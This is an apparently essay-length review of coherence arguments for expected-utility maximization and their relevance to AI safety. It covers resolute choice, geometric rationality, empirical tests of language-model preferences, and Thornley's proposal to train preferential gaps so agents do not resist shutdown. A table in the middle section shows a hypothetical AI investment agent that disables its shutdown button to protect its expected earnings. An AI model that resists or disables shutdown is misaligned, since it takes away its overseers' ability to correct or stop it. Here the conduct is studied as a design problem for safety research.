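In March 2026, users of the forum LessWrong debated whether independence is like Euclid's parallel postulate, which one can replace without contradiction to get a different geometry. The case for dropping independence relied on resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in 1990. A resolute agent chooses the best plan for the whole decision tree and carries it out. In the switch example, it pays one cent to move the switch to B and leaves it there, so it pays only for a change it wanted.

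Critics object that the resolute agent acts against its own preferences at the second choice, when it could have a guaranteed million. Defenders of resolute choice compare this to keeping a promise that has become a burden. An agent could instead predict its later choices and plan around them, but this doesn't always prevent losses. Suppose the switch starts at B and the agent knows that it will want to move it to A after the toss. It would pay a cent now to have the switch glued in place, although it could have kept B for free by leaving the switch alone.

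A weaker part of the case in 2026 was the claim that investors who maximize the long-run growth of their wealth violate independence. Several commenters pointed out that, for bets that compound, maximizing long-run growth means maximizing the expected logarithm of final wealth, which is an expected utility.

Scott Garrabrant's theory of geometric rationality rejects the independence axiom. In this theory, an agent has several utility functions and chooses the lottery with the highest geometric mean of expected utilities across them. Suppose one part of an agent cares only about a beach holiday and another only about a mountain holiday, and each assigns utility 1 to its preferred holiday and 0 to the other. Either holiday has a geometric mean of 0, but a coin flip between them has a geometric mean of 0.5. The agent therefore prefers the coin flip to both holidays, which violates even the weaker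 axiom of betweenness. With two parts of equal weight, this rule is equivalent to maximizing the product in Nash's bargaining solution, and it has a similar appeal as a fair compromise.

After the coin has selected the beach, an agent that considered only its remaining options would want to flip again. An agent will accept the result only if it still gives weight to the fact that the coin could have selected the mountains. In a comment on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, Garrabrant says that every argument for utility he knows assumes that agents stop caring about the possibilities an observation rules out. He thinks reflectively stable agents would keep caring about them.

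The theorem about successors doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that only the lotteries still on offer matter, and Garrabrant denies that assumption. Reflective stability therefore can't settle the dispute about independence until we decide whether possibilities that did not occur may affect a choice.

### Rational, likely and dangerous

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms. This does not imply that AI agents will satisfy them, because a very capable agent can still violate a requirement of rationality. Developers might also train agents that satisfy the axioms even if rationality did not require it.

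Katja Grace uses coherence arguments to predict how agents will behave rather than to establish what rationality requires. She thinks the arguments imply a force toward goal-directed behaviour, since an agent that does worse by its own standards has a reason to change. The strength of this force depends on how often the agent meets situations where it loses something. Training that rewards profit will probably remove cyclic preferences that traders often exploit, but it puts no such pressure on an agent that has gaps in its preferences and avoids dominated plans. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that the argument from exploitation fails, although he thinks how it fails helps show how to model advanced AI.

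Maximizing expected utility does not by itself imply that an agent will be dangerous, for example by seeking power or resisting shutdown. Rohin Shah has pointed out that almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the history the agent brings about and 0 to every other.

To predict such behaviour, one has to know which outcomes have high utility for the agent. An agent that wants as much money as possible at the end of the year has a reason to stay switched on until then, while one that only wants to answer the current question may not. Showing that AI agents will not maximize expected utility would also not be enough to establish that they are safe. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* asks whether minds could develop into other stable forms, and warns that these might also kill us if they were powerful enough.

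### Agents with deliberate gaps

In 2025 Thornley proposed training AI agents to have preferential gaps so that they would not resist shutdown. An agent would prefer one course of events to another only if shutdown came at the same time in both. For example, an agent that manages investments might prefer earning $5 million to earning $4 million if shutdown comes in December either way. But it would have no preference between either of these and earning $1 million before a shutdown in June. This lack of preference is a gap rather than indifference, as with the student's careers.

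Thornley proves that such preferences, together with some other conditions, lead the agent to maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be shut down in June or in December, and it could spend some of its earnings on disabling the shutdown button, which would make shutdown in June very unlikely.

| | Chance of June shutdown | Earnings if June | Earnings if December | Expected earnings | Average with equal weights |
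|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Disable the button | 1% | 0.9 | 4 | 3.97 | 2.45 |

(Earnings are in millions of dollars.)

An agent that maximizes expected earnings disables the shutdown button. Thornley's agent does not, because disabling it costs money whether shutdown comes in June or in December. Thornley's agent would make the same choice if the equal weights were replaced with any other fixed weights.

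If the coherence argument were sound, this proposal would probably fail, because a capable agent would fill the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is the more serious threat, since it gives agents a reason to fill their gaps even when nobody exploits them. But Thornley's agent gains nothing by starting to care how likely an early shutdown is. It cares only about how much it earns if shutdown comes in June and how much it earns if shutdown comes in December, and making a December shutdown more likely increases neither amount.

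The greater risk seems to be that training won't produce these preferences. If developers reward an agent for its total profit, they reward it for staying switched on as well as for investing successfully. Thornley's agents would need training that rewards good performance for each length of time they might run, without rewarding them for running longer.

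## Measurements of coherence in AI models

Training preferential gaps into an agent, or keeping them out, requires a way to measure the agent's preferences. Researchers have mostly studied language models, which can answer thousands of questions about their preferences.

The best-known study is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they presented two of these as options A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all released before 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of AI.

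### From choices to utilities

The order of the options can affect the answer, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times in each order. They could not ask about all 124,750 pairs, so by default they used about 9,000, mainly pairs of outcomes that seemed close in utility.

They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

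Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time. If both spreads are 0.5, it does so 92% of the time.

A good fit should also predict choices that were not used to make it. In the conference version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues compare GPT-4o with a program that answers at random.

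| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the more frequent answer | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Preferences predicted correctly in new pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |

(The random program scores above 50% on the first measure because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly.)

Preference cycles, which violate transitivity, became rarer in larger models and fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest. Choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Utility functions also predicted preferences better in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

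To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by probability. The difference was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.87). The trend was weaker for events with unstated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 election should be the weighted average of the utilities of each possible Democratic candidate winning.

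These utilities are estimated from how often a model changes its answer, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's come from finding lotteries that are exactly as good as a given prize, so this is not quite a test of their axioms. If a model maximized expected utility and never changed its answers, they would show the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, so the model could fail the test despite satisfying every axiom.

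Utilities also fit the choices of newer models well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. The models also passed transitivity checks.

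### What forced choices hide

A model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot violate completeness. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness and found that larger models answered the same question more consistently. But an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences without being decisive, and an agent with gaps in its preferences can look decisive if it habitually picks one option.

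GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car and the car over $1,000, whichever option came first. When the amount was $3,000, it answered "A", the first option, in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and they found that the utilities fit much better as a result.

The same answers are consistent with a preferential gap. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, it should choose the money in both orders at $3,100. If it still answered "A" both times, despite preferring $3,100 to $3,000 in a direct comparison, that would suggest a gap. The three amounts in the example are too far apart to distinguish a gap from indifference.

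A good fit does not rule out a gap either. Suppose that $3,000 has an average utility of 0 and $3,100 has 0.1, both with a spread of 0.02, while the car has an average of 0.05 and a spread of 1. The formula then predicts that the model almost always chooses $3,100 over $3,000, but chooses the car about half the time against either amount. An agent with a gap might answer this way, but the formula represents the pattern as random variation in the car's utility.

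Adding "can't decide" as an answer may not be enough to reveal gaps in a model's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested whether models could work out another person's preferences from partial information. For example, a person's ranking of four gifts does not determine whether they would rather have the best and the worst or the two in the middle. In a test of such bundles, two models almost never gave the correct answer that the information was insufficient, although they answered every matching question that did have an answer. The test did not measure the models' own preferences, but a model that overlooks gaps in other people's preferences may also fail to report gaps in its own.

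### Wording and behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software-engineering tasks. The resulting utilities remained highly correlated.

Changes that clarify the question can have larger effects. From choices about saving people with terminal illnesses, Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The question did not say what would happen to the other group, so a model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. When someone reran the published code on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, adding to each option that the other group would die, the differences between nationalities and between religions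 became much smaller. Mazeika agreed in reply that the models do not have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

Small changes of wording seem to leave the ranking of outcomes fairly stable but alter the size of the differences between them. This is a serious problem for expected utility, which depends on those sizes.

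It is also unclear whether models act on these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predict more than answers of "A" or "B", but the question was plainly hypothetical.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between utility and behaviour. If an outcome that a model ranks highly does not motivate it, the ranking is poor evidence that the model pursues that outcome as a goal. The coherence argument is about what agents do, so stated preferences support it only as far as they predict actions.

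### Tests of particular axioms

Researchers can also test independence and the other axioms directly, without estimating utilities. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested language models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. According to Andrews's summary in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), violations were widespread, but there were substantially fewer when models reasoned more before answering.

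Choices that violate expected utility theory do not always show which axiom failed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies its method to language models, cites Isaac Levi's explanation of the choices people make in the Allais paradox. Levi proposed that these people satisfy independence but violate completeness, because they cannot fully compare the options. A forced choice does not distinguish this from a preference that violates independence.

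Andrews proposes using theorems about finite sets of choices instead, because some axioms, such as continuity, have no content when there are only finitely many options. Suppose a model has $10 to spend. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, it buys two apples and four loaves. When the prices are reversed, it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, it could have made the other purchase for $8 and had $2 left, so no utility function that always values more food can explain both choices. The conflict disappears if we count the other purchase as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of the budget, so economists give these choices an efficiency score of 0.8, where 1 is fully consistent.

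In a 2023 experiment that Andrews describes, GPT-3.5's average score was above 0.997, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. The test used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which makes it easier to pass. Andrews also reports a 2025 experiment in which giving models a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made their choices considerably less consistent.

One can measure how incoherent a model's beliefs are by the largest profit per dollar staked that a Dutch book can guarantee against it. Andrews cites 2025 work that constructed Dutch books and money pumps against language models, so at least some models have exploitable beliefs and preferences.

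More recent models avoid some obvious errors of this kind, but their probabilities can still be incoherent. *OptimismBench* (2026) checked whether models ever give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did so in English, and Mistral Large did so in 10% of cases. But all five models erred in 28% to 33% of cases when tested on whether their probabilities move in the right direction as a relevant quantity changes.

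### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a different kind of incoherence. They asked whether AI models' mistakes look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like random failure. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, which comes from its average behaviour, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

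The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on scientific questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence increased with the length of the models' reasoning and the number of actions they took. Longer attempts at the same task also had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, with similar accuracy, so the increase was not only because harder tasks take longer.

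In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

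In their summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures are increasingly dominated by incoherence "rather than systematic misalignment". The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that incoherence is measured as the share of error due to variance, which doesn't show how large the total error is. By this measure, a rock counts as coherent, while a model with a tiny variance and an even smaller bias counts as highly incoherent.

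A simple case supports this objection. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. With squared errors, the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the total error is 2(1 − p), so error-incoherence is exactly p. Raising the accuracy from 10% to 90% therefore raises error-incoherence from 10% to 90%, even though the wrong answer is still always the same. This makes it risky to compare error-incoherence between models of different accuracy. The result about longer attempts is more convincing because the attempts compared had similar accuracy.

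Error-incoherence is also largely unrelated to the axioms of preference. An agent with cyclic preferences may choose the same way every time, but a trader can still take its money by leading it around the cycle and charging for each swap. A model with a consistent goal may also make random mistakes in pursuing it. The study is evidence about how reliably models carry out long tasks, which matters for predicting accidents, but it does not test whether they maximize expected utility.

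### Explaining a good fit

A utility function that fits a model's choices describes the choices the researchers sampled. The fit does not show that the model had to choose this way because of the axioms, or that training against exploitation produced the pattern. At least three other explanations are plausible.

- Models may learn consistent preferences from human writing. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble each other, and suspect that overlapping training data is the reason.
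- Developers may train completeness into them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the human judgements used to align AI generally come from forced choices, in which people cannot say that two options are incomparable.
- Coherence may be a side effect of training for accuracy. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made its forecasts more consistent with each other, although the training did not reward consistency.

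Mazeika and colleagues tested finished chat models, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Measuring the same model after each stage of training would help. If a utility function already fits well when the model has only learned to predict text, exploitation in later training cannot be the original cause.

One could test the effect of exploitation directly by training two copies of a model on the same trading tasks, but exposing only one copy to traders who exploit cycles and gaps in its preferences. If exploitation produces general coherence, that copy should become more coherent than the other, including on outcomes that never came up in trading.

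Testing whether exploitation also removes preferential gaps would require the copies to have some at the start. The traders could then use Chang's money pump, which leads from an option A through an incomparable option B to a slightly worse version of A. If training closes the gap, a small improvement to either A or B should determine which one the model picks in a new choice between them. If the model instead learns to take account of options it has turned down, as Thornley suggests, it will refuse the last swap but still show the gap when it is first offered A and B.
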